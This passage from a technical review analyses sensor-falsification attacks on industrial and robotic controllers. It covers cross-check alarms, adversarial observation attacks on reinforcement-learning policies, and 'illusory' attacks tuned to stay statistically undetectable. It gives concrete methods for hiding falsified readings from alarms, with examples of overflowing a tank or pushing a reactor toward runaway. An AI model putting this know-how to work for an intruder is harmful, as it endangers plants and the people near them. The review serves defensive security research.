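The number of compromised sensors that can be tolerated doesn't depend on the control law, provided the estimator knows the commands. Designers can therefore put a resilient estimator in front of an ordinary controller. In the noise-free model, this would also work for a fragile neural controller, because it would receive the exact state whatever the compromised sensors reported.

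Real sensors are noisy, and the estimator can magnify small errors. In the two-tank example, suppose an intruder can shift the lower reading by 2 mm in either direction, as with the three transmitters above. If he shifts it down at the first step and up at the second, the calculated upper level is off by (0.002 + 0.9·0.002)/0.1 = 0.038 m. An estimator that used more than two steps could reduce this error. But a learned controller that receives such estimates may have to cope with errors of a few centimetres, even though no uncompromised sensor is off by more than 2 mm.

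### Predicting each sensor from the others

Secure state estimation needs a good linear model of the plant. Where engineers have no such model but plenty of data, they can train a predictor for each sensor that uses the readings of the others. An alarm for sensor s then goes off if

|y_s − f_s(the other readings)| > τ_s

where f_s is the predictor and τ_s the threshold.

For example, this limits an intruder in a room with three thermometers that should all read the same. The detector predicts each reading as the average of the other two and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 1 °C. An intruder who controls one thermometer can make it read 1 °C too low without setting off the alarm. If he controls two, he can make the one he cares about read 1.33 °C too low by making the other read 0.67 °C too low. He can't go further, because the uncompromised thermometer would then appear more than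 1 °C too high. If he controls all three, he can report any temperature as long as they agree.

For the same reason, replayed data hides an attack poorly when an intruder can replay only some of the readings. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) found this in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*.

*Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2018) tested these cross-checks on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant often used as a benchmark in control research. It has 41 measurements and 12 inputs that the controllers can adjust. Five measurements are critical for safety: the pressure, level and temperature of the reactor, and the levels in two other vessels, the separator and the stripper. In one run, false readings drove the reactor's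 pressure above 3,000 kPa, beyond its safety limit, in about two hours.

The researchers trained three predictors for each critical sensor on simulations of normal operation: a linear model, a neural network with two to four hidden layers, and an average of the two. The attacker knew the whole system, including the predictors and thresholds. He could alter up to B readings, and the researchers varied B when testing attacks on the reactor's pressure reading. He tried to make a critical reading as low as possible without triggering an alarm, because the controller responds to the false reading. If the pressure reading is too low, for example, the controller raises the real pressure.

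The neural predictor was more accurate than the linear one on normal data, but it usually let the attacker falsify the critical reading further, often much further. The averaged predictor also tended to be more vulnerable than the linear one. In slides for a talk later that year, Ghafouri and colleagues said the neural network was the more vulnerable predictor for reactor pressure.

The difference in search methods makes this result more convincing. The researchers could calculate the worst attack on the linear predictor exactly, but for the neural network they had to repeatedly approximate the network by a linear function, take a small step, and check that no alarm went off. This kind of search can miss the worst attack, so the neural predictor may be even more vulnerable than it appeared.

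In this study, the alarm used neural networks and the plant had a conventional control law. A fragile alarm lets an attacker falsify readings by more without setting it off, which can harm a plant with any kind of controller. But the fragility matters only if the attacker controls at least two sensors. The alarm predicts the pressure without using the pressure reading, so an attacker who controls only that reading can't change the prediction. He can lower the reading to at most the alarm threshold below the prediction, whether the predictor is linear or neural.

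The study is also limited evidence of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues scored attacks by how far the false reading was from the real one, not by what happened to the reactor. Their alarm was stateless, so a stateful one, like CUSUM at SWaT, might have restricted the attacker more.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, reached a more favourable conclusion about neural alarms. They tested small networks on three public datasets against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. To avoid detection, the attacker had to give up the physical effect he wanted. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that networks trained on data that obey physical laws deserve more trust than others.

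The two findings are compatible, because a neural alarm can be good enough to stop an attack and still be easier to fool than a linear one. The detectors also differed, since Kravchik and Shabtai's networks could use patterns over time, which give the attacker more to imitate. Neither result shows whether neural alarms in general are safe, but Ghafouri and colleagues' result shows that better accuracy on normal data doesn't guarantee robustness to an attacker.

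### Moving the thresholds

The defender can also restrict the attacker by anticipating his attack when choosing the thresholds. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a game in which the defender sets all the thresholds and the attacker then picks his best undetected attack. They keep the total number of false alarms about the same, redistributing them between sensors.

Their procedure starts from ordinary thresholds and calculates the best attack on each critical sensor. It then lowers the threshold where the attack achieves most, raises it where the attack achieves least, and repeats until there is no more improvement. In the simulated plant, the stripper's level was the most exposed reading and the reactor's temperature the least, so the first step lowered the threshold for the level and raised it for the temperature. The target was one false alarm an hour.

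The new thresholds made the worst undetected falsification significantly smaller without increasing the total number of false alarms. The most vulnerable sensors became harder to falsify, but some others became easier. This trade-off makes sense if the attacker will always choose the weakest point and errors of the same size are about equally harmful everywhere. If a small error in the reactor's temperature were more dangerous than a large one in the stripper's level, the defender would have to weight errors by the harm they cause.

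They tested this only with the linear predictor. With a neural predictor, the defender would have to rely on a search that may miss the worst attack, and so might loosen the alarm on a sensor that only appears safe.

### One false reading and the command

If a false reading gets past these checks, or there are none, its effect depends on the controller. For a linear controller without memory,

u = b + w₁·y₁ + w₂·y₂ + … + w_n·y_n

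the most that channel i can change the command is its weight times its range,

|w_i| · (highest reading − lowest reading)

An engineer can read this off the controller's settings. The other readings don't affect it, except that the actuator limits may cut it short.

In a neural controller, a channel's influence can depend on the other readings. Suppose there are two readings, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the intruder controls the reading a but not b. One controller is linear and the other is a network with a single unit that responds only when a + b is more than 1:

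linear: u = 0.15 + 0.1·a + 0.6·b

network: u = 0.3 + 0.1·a + 0.6·max(0, a + b − 1)

The table gives the largest change in valve opening that the intruder can cause by moving a from 0 to 1.

| Honest reading b | Linear controller | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 10 points | 40 points |
| 1 | 10 points | 70 points |

An engineer who tested the network only while b was near 0 would conclude that a hardly matters. An intruder could wait until the plant entered a state with a high b, then change a alone to move the valve by 70 points. The network isn't fragile, since a change of 0.01 in a never moves the valve by more than 0.7 points.

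### Sensitivity to a few arbitrary inputs

This weakness needs its own measure. For a controller u, current readings y and a number k of compromised channels, the sensitivity to a few arbitrary inputs is the largest value of

|u(y′) − u(y)|

over all y′ that differ from y in at most k readings, where those readings can take any value in their sensors' ranges. For a linear controller, it can be no more than the sum of the k largest products of weight and range. For a neural controller, it has to be found separately for each plant state.

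Robustness to small changes in all inputs doesn't ensure that an attacker who controls only a few sensors has little effect on the output. For example, suppose two linear controllers each take fifty readings, scaled from 0 to 1. The first gives every reading a weight of 0.02, and the second gives one reading a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. If every reading rises by 0.01, both outputs rise by 0.01. But an attacker who controls a single sensor can move the first controller's output by at most 0.02, and can move the second's by up to 1 if that sensor is the one it uses.

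| | Equal weights | One reading only |
|---|---|---|
| All readings wrong by up to 0.01 | 1 point | 1 point |
| One reading completely arbitrary | up to 2 points | up to 100 points |

The two controllers would score as equally robust in a test with small errors in every reading, yet one false reading can change the second controller's command fifty times as much as the first's. Their Lipschitz constants are also equal if the distance between inputs is measured by the largest change in any single reading. When an attacker can falsify a reading by as much as the sensor's full range, the bound from a Lipschitz constant may be too loose to rule out any command.

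Conversely, a controller can withstand a few false readings but be sensitive to small errors in all of them. For example, it could take the median of fifty readings and multiply any deviation from normal by 20. If the honest readings all agree, one false reading has no effect, but an error of 0.01 in every reading moves the valve by 20 percentage points. Training a controller to withstand small errors everywhere is therefore a different problem from protecting it against a few bad sensors.

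For a small k, the groups of channels are easy to list: 41 readings give 820 pairs and 10,660 groups of three. Checking each group is harder, because the other 38 or 39 readings can take many values and a channel may be influential only in a few rare plant states. Methods such as the one by Wang and colleagues could in principle bound the command for each group by letting that group's readings vary over their whole range while the others stay near normal. Wider ranges usually make such bounds looser, so a safe controller might fail the test.

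### Which sensors the intruder has

In many conventional plants, a level controller reads only one sensor, a level transmitter. An intruder who controls that transmitter can put the controller's valve in any position, but one who controls only a flow meter elsewhere in the plant can't move the valve through this controller.

If a learned controller reads all 41 measurements, a false level reading might no longer be enough to open the valve fully, because the controller also uses the other readings. But the flow meter now has some influence on the valve, and that influence may be large in a rare plant state.

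If the intruder already controls the level transmitter, the sceptics are right that fragility doesn't matter for that valve. If he controls only the flow meter, any influence it gives him over the valve is new. The designers can remove that influence by not giving the controller the flow reading, but they would lose whatever the reading adds to its performance in normal operation.

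## Neural control policies under small observation errors

Research on reinforcement learning usually assumes an attacker who alters every reading at once but only slightly, rather than one who fully controls a few channels. Most of this work uses simulated robots rather than industrial plants, but it contains some of the clearest measurements of fragility in learned controllers, or policies.

### True state, false observation

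*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual model of this problem, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a reinforcement-learning policy observes the state, issues a command and receives a reward, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the command. The state-adversarial version adds an adversary and, for every state s, a set B(s) of permitted observations. At each step the adversary picks an observation ŝ from B(s), and the policy chooses its command from ŝ. The plant's next state still depends on its true state s and the command. For the constructed tank, s is the true level, and B(s) could be every reading within 1 cm of it.

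The adversary tries to make the expected total reward as low as possible, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ. Against a fixed policy π, the lowest total he can achieve from state s satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[ r + γ·V(s′) ]

where r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state when the plant is in s and receives the command π(ŝ). Zhang and colleagues prove that applying this equation over and over converges to the right answer.

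The policy that performs best without an adversary can perform very badly against one. In their three-state example, the best ordinary policy earns no reward under attack, while a policy that chooses commands randomly is unaffected and still earns some reward. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state once the adversary responds to it.

Their main theorem limits the loss to α·D. Here D is the largest difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the policy's command probabilities at a true state and at any permitted observation of it. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a mistake in the constant α and corrected it to

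α = 2·R / (1 − γ)²

with R for the largest possible reward in one step. For γ = 0.99 this gives 20,000·R. But the total reward can only lie between −100·R and 100·R, so the bound is uninformative unless D is below 0.01. The theorem gives a reason to train policies that respond alike to neighbouring readings, but it is no use for estimating how much harm to expect.

### The worst step and the worst sequence

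The false reading that changes the command most is not always the most harmful one. The changed command may cause little damage, and it may move the plant to a state where the attacker can do less damage later.

Suppose an attacker can jolt a valve at any step, causing a loss of 5 points, after which the plant returns to normal. He can instead nudge the plant into a neighbouring state, which causes a loss of 1 point at that step and 20 points at every later step. Over ten steps, an attacker who always chooses the largest immediate loss causes a total loss of 50 points, while one who nudges the plant at the first step causes 1 + 9·20 = 181. The term γ·V(s′) in the equation accounts for this difference.

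Solving the equation exactly is practical only for small problems. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, instead trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, giving it a point for every point the policy lost. The attacker can treat a fixed policy as part of the environment, so it doesn't need the policy's gradients or any other knowledge of its internals, but it must run the policy many times.

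### Four simulated robots

The 2021 paper compared this learned attack with simpler ones on four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, Ant has four, and HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner. Each earns reward mainly for moving forward. The policies take 11 to 111 numbers as input, such as joint angles and speeds.

The budget ε limits the error in each reading separately, after the reading is rescaled, usually by dividing it by its standard deviation. With that rescaling, an ε of 0.15 allows an error of up to 15% of a standard deviation. The ordinary policies were trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method. The robust ones were trained with SA-PPO, Zhang and colleagues' 2020 version, which also penalises a policy for changing its command when the readings vary within ε. The table gives average rewards over 50 runs.

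| Robot and budget | Training | No attack | Random errors | Largest command change | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | Ordinary | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 |
| | Robust | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | Ordinary | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 |
| | Robust | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
| Ant, 0.15 | Ordinary | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 |
| | Robust | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 2,511 |
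| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Ordinary | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |
| | Robust | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,028 |

Random errors reduced the ordinary Ant policy's reward by 7%, and the attack that changes the command most at each step reduced it by 69%. The learned attack made the reward negative, which means the robot ran the wrong way. An earlier attack by the same group had only slowed the robot nearly to a standstill.

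But random errors reduced the ordinary Walker2d policy's reward by a third, almost as much as the largest command changes did. In the 2020 paper, random errors of the same size reduced another ordinary Walker2d policy's reward by only 3%. Two policies from the same training method can evidently differ a lot, and a single policy's scores often varied by more than 1,000 points between runs. Ordinary noise would probably reveal the sensitivity of a policy like the first one before an intruder exploited it.

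Robust training helped in every case, but on HalfCheetah it halved the reward without an attack. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If p is the share of runs under attack, the two HalfCheetah policies earn the same on average when

7,117·(1 − p) − 660·p = 3,632·(1 − p) + 3,028·p

which gives p ≈ 0.49. For Ant the break-even share is 29%. The best policies in the 2021 paper did much better. They remembered past readings and had trained against a learned attacker as well as with the penalty, and their break-even shares were about 15% for HalfCheetah and 7% for Ant. As in Raff and colleagues' cost model, the shares would fall further if an attack could do expensive damage, since these rewards treat a wrecked machine as merely a low score.

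### Stronger attackers and better training

The 2020 and 2021 scores are out of date because attacks and training have both improved. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) repeated the Hopper test with newer attacks at the same budget of 0.075. An ordinary policy scored 3,081 without an attack, 2,923 under random errors and 79 under the worst attack. Random errors reduced its reward by 5%, and errors chosen by the attacker reduced it by 97%. A policy trained with SA-PPO scored 3,518, 2,835 and 1,286 under the same three conditions.

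The learned attack from 2021, which brought the ordinary policy down to 79, needs practice but uses no gradients. The argument over whether real attackers compute gradients therefore matters less for controllers than for phishing detectors.

The highest worst-case scores come from *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and two 2026 papers by Andam and colleagues. The 2026 Hopper figure comes from the second of these, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026).

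| Robot and budget | 2025: no attack | 2025: random errors | 2025: worst attack | 2026: no attack | 2026: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,566 | 3,537 | 1,990 | 2,600 | 1,569 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,755 | 4,848 | 4,303 | 5,585 | 4,644 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5,053 | 5,058 | 4,860 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 4,901 | 4,807 | 3,197 | – | – |

The best policies now lose about 4% of their reward on HalfCheetah under the most damaging attack tried on them, but they still lose about 40% on Hopper.

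The 2025 and 2026 results are not directly comparable, because the 2026 tests were much harder. Andam and colleagues ran 2,328 attackers against each policy, while earlier papers used 30 to 216. The 2025 figures also come from the best of six settings for each robot. With a different setting, Li and colleagues' Hopper policy had a worst-case score of 601 instead of 1,990, and their Walker2d policy had one of 650 instead of 4,303.

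Testing against only a few attackers can make a policy look much safer than it is. Andam and colleagues tried 432 variants of one attack on policies from six training methods, and the variants that worked best against one policy seldom worked best against another. One method that its inventors had presented as robust scored 5,666 on HalfCheetah without an attack and −89 under the worst attack. When Andam and colleagues combined that method with the SA-PPO penalty, its worst score rose to about 4,400.

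Such results can change a lot between evaluations. SA-PPO's worst-case score on Walker2d was 2,908 in the 2021 paper, 997 in the 2025 test and 401 in 2026. Some of that drop must come from differences between training runs and software versions, since its Hopper score stayed between about 1,100 and 1,300 throughout.

Researchers also disagree about whether robust policies must perform worse in normal operation. Li and colleagues prove that, apart from rare exceptional states, the best ordinary policy is also the best under attack. Their proof assumes a finite list of possible commands, which a continuously adjustable valve does not have. Even if the loss in performance is avoidable in theory, every policy trained so far may still show it. In the 2026 tests, the Hopper policy with the best worst-case score earned 2,600 without an attack, compared with 3,555 for the SA-PPO policy.

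Running a full set of attackers against one training method on one robot took 1,382 hours of processor time. An intruder with a copy of the controller and a good simulator of the plant could do that much computing. An intruder who had to practise on the running plant would probably end up with an attack closer to the average than to the most damaging.

### Losses without a neural network

Not all of these losses are due to fragility. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper gives an example with no neural network. An agent must cross a small grid to a target while avoiding traps, and it looks up the best move for each square in a table. An attacker who can report a neighbouring square instead of the true one can keep the agent from ever reaching the target and repeatedly lead it into a trap. A policy that also used past observations, with only eight memory states, almost eliminated the harm.

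The grid agent fails because neighbouring squares require different moves, and a controller that can't tell the squares apart will sometimes make the wrong move. The same can happen to a robot that is about to lose its balance, or to a plant operating close to a limit. Testing a conventional controller on the same task with the same false readings would show how much of the loss is unavoidable, but none of the benchmark tables includes such a test.

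The 2020 paper comes closest to isolating fragility in a test on an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller has to keep upright by moving a cart. The policy earns a point for every step in which the pole stays up, to a maximum of 1,000. With a budget of 0.3, the results were:

| Training | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 92 |
| Robust, approximate search for the worst reading | 1,000 | 423 |
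| Robust, calculated bounds | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All three policies balanced the pole perfectly in normal operation. The attacker had the same access and budget each time, yet one policy soon dropped the pole and another never did. Robust training directly penalises how much the command changes between neighbouring readings, so fragility is the natural explanation for the difference. This is good evidence that fragility matters when something limits the size of the false readings.

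The result has weaknesses. The test used the strongest attack of 2020, and the learned attack of 2021 might have defeated the robust policy too. The score was capped at 1,000, so it doesn't show whether one policy held the pole more steadily than another. The error limit of 0.3 is also large. In Wang and colleagues' earlier pole simulation, errors of up to 0.07 degrees never came close to making the pole fall.

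### Where the budget comes from

The benchmark results apply to a plant only if something there keeps every false reading within ε of the true value. The papers don't derive ε from an alarm threshold. Andam and colleagues say they used the standard values of ε to make their results comparable with earlier ones, and *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library of robust training methods, uses Zhang and colleagues' values of 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) replaces the single number with a separate limit for each reading, which can also depend on the state. This is closer to a plant, where one sensor may have a tight cross-check and another none.

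In physical units the standard budgets are not absurd. The level of the SWaT tank moves between 0.5 and 0.8 m. If it spends equal time at every height, its standard deviation is

0.3 / √12 ≈ 0.087 m

and an ε of 0.15 allows an error of 1.3 cm, close to the 1 cm in the constructed example. A quantity that the controller holds constant is different, because most of the variation in its readings is noise. There, an error of 0.15 standard deviations would be smaller than the sensor's ordinary errors.

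The form of the limit is a bigger problem than its size. The benchmark attacker can change all 111 of Ant's readings, which leaves no untouched sensor to check them against. In a plant, the main remaining obstacle would be a model-based alarm, and such alarms let errors build up at SWaT and in the heater experiment. An attacker with this much access could often break the benchmark's rules without setting off an alarm. The rules fit better where every important reading has a trusted second sensor that limits the error, or where there is no attacker and the "attack" represents the worst case of ordinary measurement error. Zhang and colleagues give bounded sensor error as their example of a permitted set.

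The benchmark tests also had no alarm for the attacker to avoid. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) placed a filter between the attacker and the policy in a driving simulator. The policy chose among five motorway manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or slowing down. Without the filter, a simple gradient-based attack raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. The filter, which averaged three cleaned-up versions of the readings, reduced the rate to 0.09. However, the attacker calculated the false readings without accounting for the filter, so an attacker who knew about it might have caused more collisions.

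### Falling robots and filling tanks

The robots have motors with limited strength, as a valve has a limited opening, and those limits didn't save them. What sets them apart from most plants is how quickly a mistake grows. If a pole with a weight at the top, one metre up, leans by 1 mm and nobody corrects it, the lean after t seconds is about

1 mm · cosh(t / 0.32)

and reaches 10 cm in 1.7 seconds. In the same time, a fully open valve raises the water in the constructed tank by 1.7 mm. A policy that balances something has to be right nearly all the time, so an attacker needs only a brief run of bad commands.

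A tank's inertia protects it only from commands that keep changing direction. If false readings make the valve swing between fully open and shut every second, the level stays within about a millimetre of where it was, although the valve will wear out sooner. If they hold the valve open, the water keeps rising. The attacks in the benchmark can do either, and the learned attack is trained to find whichever does more harm over the whole run. Its advantage over the attack that causes the largest command changes could therefore be even greater in a slow plant, where a single large jump in the command barely affects the level.

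Some plants are more like the pole. A reactor whose heat speeds up its own reaction may run at a temperature it would quickly leave without control. False readings could do harm before an operator could respond, and the benchmark results are a better guide to such a reactor than to a tank.

### The missing comparison

Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded attackers without a budget, because with unlimited false readings "the problem can become trivial". For the inverted pendulum it almost certainly is. An attacker who can report any angle can make a pole that leans left appear to lean right, and every working controller will then push the cart the wrong way. The robust and ordinary policies would both drop the pole, and the 908-point gap between them at a budget of 0.3 would shrink to nearly nothing.

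The extra harm from fragility is therefore a function of the budget b,

X(b) = H_learned(b) − H_conventional(b)

where H is the greatest harm an attacker can do to a plant under each controller, and both controllers perform equally well without an attack. At b = 0 it is zero by construction. With an unlimited budget and a single valve it is zero again, by the sceptics' argument. In the constructed tank with repeated faults, it is large from a permitted error of 1 cm up to 45 cm.

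None of the benchmark papers measures X(b). Their experiments don't include a conventional controller, a running alarm or an attacker who can write arbitrary sensor values, and they measure harm as lost reward rather than physical damage such as spilled water or a ruined compressor. They establish that small, chosen errors can ruin a neural policy that random errors of the same size barely affect, and that better training can prevent much of the loss. We can't infer from their scores how much a fragile controller would add to an intruder's ability to do harm in a process plant.

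## Large falsifications that look statistically normal

The benchmark attackers had to keep every false reading close to the true one, but an intruder can go unnoticed without doing so. Operators and alarms have only the plant's reported history, so they can only check whether the plant could have produced it. If a pole leans two degrees to the left and an intruder reports two degrees to the right, the reading is wrong by four degrees but looks normal, because both angles are equally ordinary. To stay unnoticed, the intruder must also make later readings respond to the controller's commands as a real pole would.

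### Measuring how normal a history looks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, replaced the limit on each reading's error with a limit on how far an attack changes the statistics of the whole history. A history h is the full sequence of readings that the controller receives and commands that it issues. Let P(h) be its probability without an attack and Q(h) its probability under the attack. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two is

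KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) · ln( P(h) / Q(h) )

summed over all possible histories. The ratio says how many times likelier a history is without the attack than with it, and the divergence is the average of its logarithm in normal operation. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and then no detector can do better than guess. An illusory attack does as much harm as possible while keeping the divergence at or below a limit ε. With ε = 0 it is perfectly undetectable.

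This is a stricter standard than staying below an alarm threshold. With normally distributed noise, a constant shift of z standard deviations adds z²/2 to the divergence at every step. The stateful alarm in the heater experiment allowed a lasting residual of 0.70 standard deviations, which adds about 0.245 per second. The attack evaded that alarm, but its readings were far from statistically normal, since after 20 seconds a detector designed to look for that shift would typically give odds of more than 100 to 1 in favour of an attack.

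### An example with one decision

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a system that starts in one of two states, A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. The controller observes the state and chooses one of two actions, and the run ends. If wrong actions earn nothing, the paper's totals imply that the right action earns 2 in state A and 1/2 in state B. Without an attack, the expected return is

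(1/3)·2 + (2/3)·(1/2) = 1

An unrestricted attacker always reports the wrong state, so the return is 0. But the controller then observes A in two-thirds of the runs instead of one-third. The divergence is (1/3)·ln 2, or about 0.23 per run, so after 20 runs the odds in favour of an attack are typically about 100 to 1.

A perfectly undetectable attacker always reports B when the state is A, but reports A only half the time when the state is B. The controller observes A with probability (2/3)·(1/2) = 1/3, exactly as it should. It chooses correctly only when the state is B and the attacker reports it truthfully, so the expected return is

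(2/3)·(1/2)·(1/2) = 1/6

An attacker who stays completely hidden can still do five-sixths of the possible damage. A limit on the size of each error would describe this attack poorly, because every false report is completely wrong.

### Simulated robots and human viewers

Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested attacks on four simulated control tasks. A detector trained on normal runs scored how unusual each step looked. A cumulative-sum test on those scores raised the alarm, and did so falsely in about 3% of normal runs. The conventional attack was the learned attack that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021. Changes to the rescaled readings were limited to a size of 0.2 for this attack and the nearly undetectable one, and to 1 for the perfectly undetectable one. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the share of runs that set off the alarm.

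| Task | No attack | Conventional attack | Nearly undetectable | Perfectly undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 500 (3%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

In the perfectly undetectable attack, the controller receives readings from a simulated robot that starts in a different but equally likely position and then follows normal physics. The controller handles the simulated robot well. The real robot receives the same commands, which do not depend on its own position, so it effectively runs without feedback. The real pole fell after about 30 steps. Hopper kept 71% of its reward in runs of 300 steps, so the harm depends on how much a system needs feedback.

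The nearly undetectable attack sometimes set off fewer alarms than normal operation. On HalfCheetah, it set off none in 1,000 runs, where normal operation would have produced about 30. A second check on the number of false alarms could detect this over many runs, though not in a single one.

Ten graduate students also watched short videos of the pole and the pendulum and marked those that looked different from an introductory video of normal behaviour. They marked 81% of the videos with the conventional attack, 32% of those with the illusory attack and 34% of those with no attack. This is weak evidence about plant operators. The pole videos were ten frames long, and the students were not good detectors, since they marked a third of the normal videos. With ten participants, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the underlying rates for the illusory attack and no attack.

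*CIVA* (2026), a later study of attacks on agents that learn a model of what they see, includes a weaker version of the illusory attack for comparison. That version penalises each false image for differing from a predicted clean one and also caps the size of the change. Because the false images must stay close to clean ones, the results are weak evidence about attackers who only have to match the statistics of a whole history. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that some attacks on observations fail against defences based on diffusion models, which are generative models that can restore corrupted inputs. Such a defence would have nothing to restore in a history with exactly the normal statistics.

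### Conditions for harm that no detector can see

Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, asked when an attacker can drive a plant into an unsafe state without any detector noticing, whatever its design. They studied controllers that use camera images as well as ordinary sensors, and assumed an attacker who can falsify both and knows how the plant behaves. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector's chance of catching it exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than ε. With P and Q swapped in the divergence, the advantage of the best detector is at most

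√(1 − e^(−KL))

A divergence of 0.01 therefore limits the advantage to about 10 percentage points, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch at most 15% of attacks. Some earlier definitions let the divergence grow with time, so a detector would eventually succeed. This definition limits the divergence over the whole history, however long it gets.

The false readings describe an imaginary plant that the controller keeps under control. The gap d between the true plant and the imaginary one receives no correction, because the controller doesn't know it exists. For a linear plant with one state,

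d(t+1) = a·d(t)

where a is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one step if nobody corrects it. The plant is open-loop unstable if a is greater than 1, and then even a tiny initial gap eventually becomes dangerous. The faster the plant diverges on its own, the less time the attacker needs.

Closed-loop convergence, the controller's ability to bring the plant back after a disturbance, helps the attacker. The false history differs slightly from the true one when it begins. The controller corrects this difference as it would any disturbance, and the reported history soon matches what the plant would have done without an attack. With a slower controller, the difference would last longer.

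In a nonlinear plant, the growth of the gap also depends on the true state, so the attacker has to estimate that state during the attack. If his estimate is exact, he can make detection as unlikely as he wants by starting with a smaller gap and waiting longer. Errors in the estimate show up in the false history and make it easier to detect. Without any estimate, he has to trade secrecy against damage. In a linear plant, he doesn't need an estimate, and Khazraei and Pajic show that he doesn't need to know the controller's settings or commands either. He needs to know only the plant's dynamics and what each sensor measures.

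Khazraei and colleagues simulated a pendulum and a car, both run by controllers trained on images with reinforcement learning. The attack pushed the pendulum into an unsafe position, and if the attacker's estimate was accurate enough, the residuals looked the same as in normal operation. The car had two alarms, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 runs, the alarms went off no more often during the attack than before it, while the car drifted away from the centre of its lane. The initial error in the car's heading was a thousandth of a radian, which at 25 m/s moves it sideways by 2.5 cm every second. A system can evidently be vulnerable even if its deviations don't grow exponentially, as long as one uncorrected error keeps adding to another.

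These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a plant that does not meet them may still be vulnerable. Khazraei and Pajic cite earlier proofs that, for linear plants with bounded noise, an attacker who controls every sensor can do unlimited harm undetected if and only if the plant is unstable.

### Which process plants fit

Many process plants partly correct themselves, as the two-heater device does, where an excess temperature shrinks by 1% a second. In a hypothetical reactor whose heat speeds up its own reaction, an excess temperature could instead grow at that rate.

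| Plant | a, for one-second steps | A gap left to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Two-heater device | 0.99 | Halves in about 69 seconds |
| Tank with a constant outflow | 1 | Stays the same |
| Reactor prone to runaway | 1.01 | Grows from 0.1 to 10 °C in under 8 minutes |

The reactor, unlike the heater, meets the conditions. Control engineers also generally describe the Tennessee Eastman process as unstable without control. Ghafouri and colleagues tested their cross-checks on this simulated chemical plant.

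The tank is a borderline case. Its gap doesn't grow by itself, so the intruder has to widen it, and each step leaves some evidence. Suppose that random variations in flow change the level by σ = 1 mm each second, and that the intruder hides a rise of D = 450 mm, enough to flood the tank, evenly over N seconds. The divergence is then

D² / (2·N·σ²)

This falls as N increases, so a patient intruder can make it as small as he likes, but reaching 0.01 would take him about 117 days. Against the alarm that allowed 1 mm a second, the same tank overflowed in 11 minutes.

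A real alarm would fall somewhere between the two, because its model is never exact. If the flow meter may be off by 1%, for example, the alarm has to tolerate a drift of 0.01 mm a second, and the intruder can hide the whole rise by spreading it over 12.5 hours. Better detection on a tank therefore mainly delays the intruder.

### Correct responses to a false history

In these attacks, the controller responds correctly to the readings it receives, but those readings don't match the plant's actual state. A smooth controller is therefore just as exposed. Khazraei and colleagues make the sceptics' argument themselves when they write that an attacker who has compromised the sensors wouldn't limit himself to small changes.

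Smoothness may even help this attacker. One of their conditions for the attack compares how quickly the controller's slope changes with how quickly the closed loop recovers. A nearly linear controller whose loop recovers quickly satisfies it easily, so smoothing a network does not defend against this attack. A controller with many sharp bends may fail the condition, but it isn't necessarily safer, because the condition is sufficient for the attack rather than necessary.

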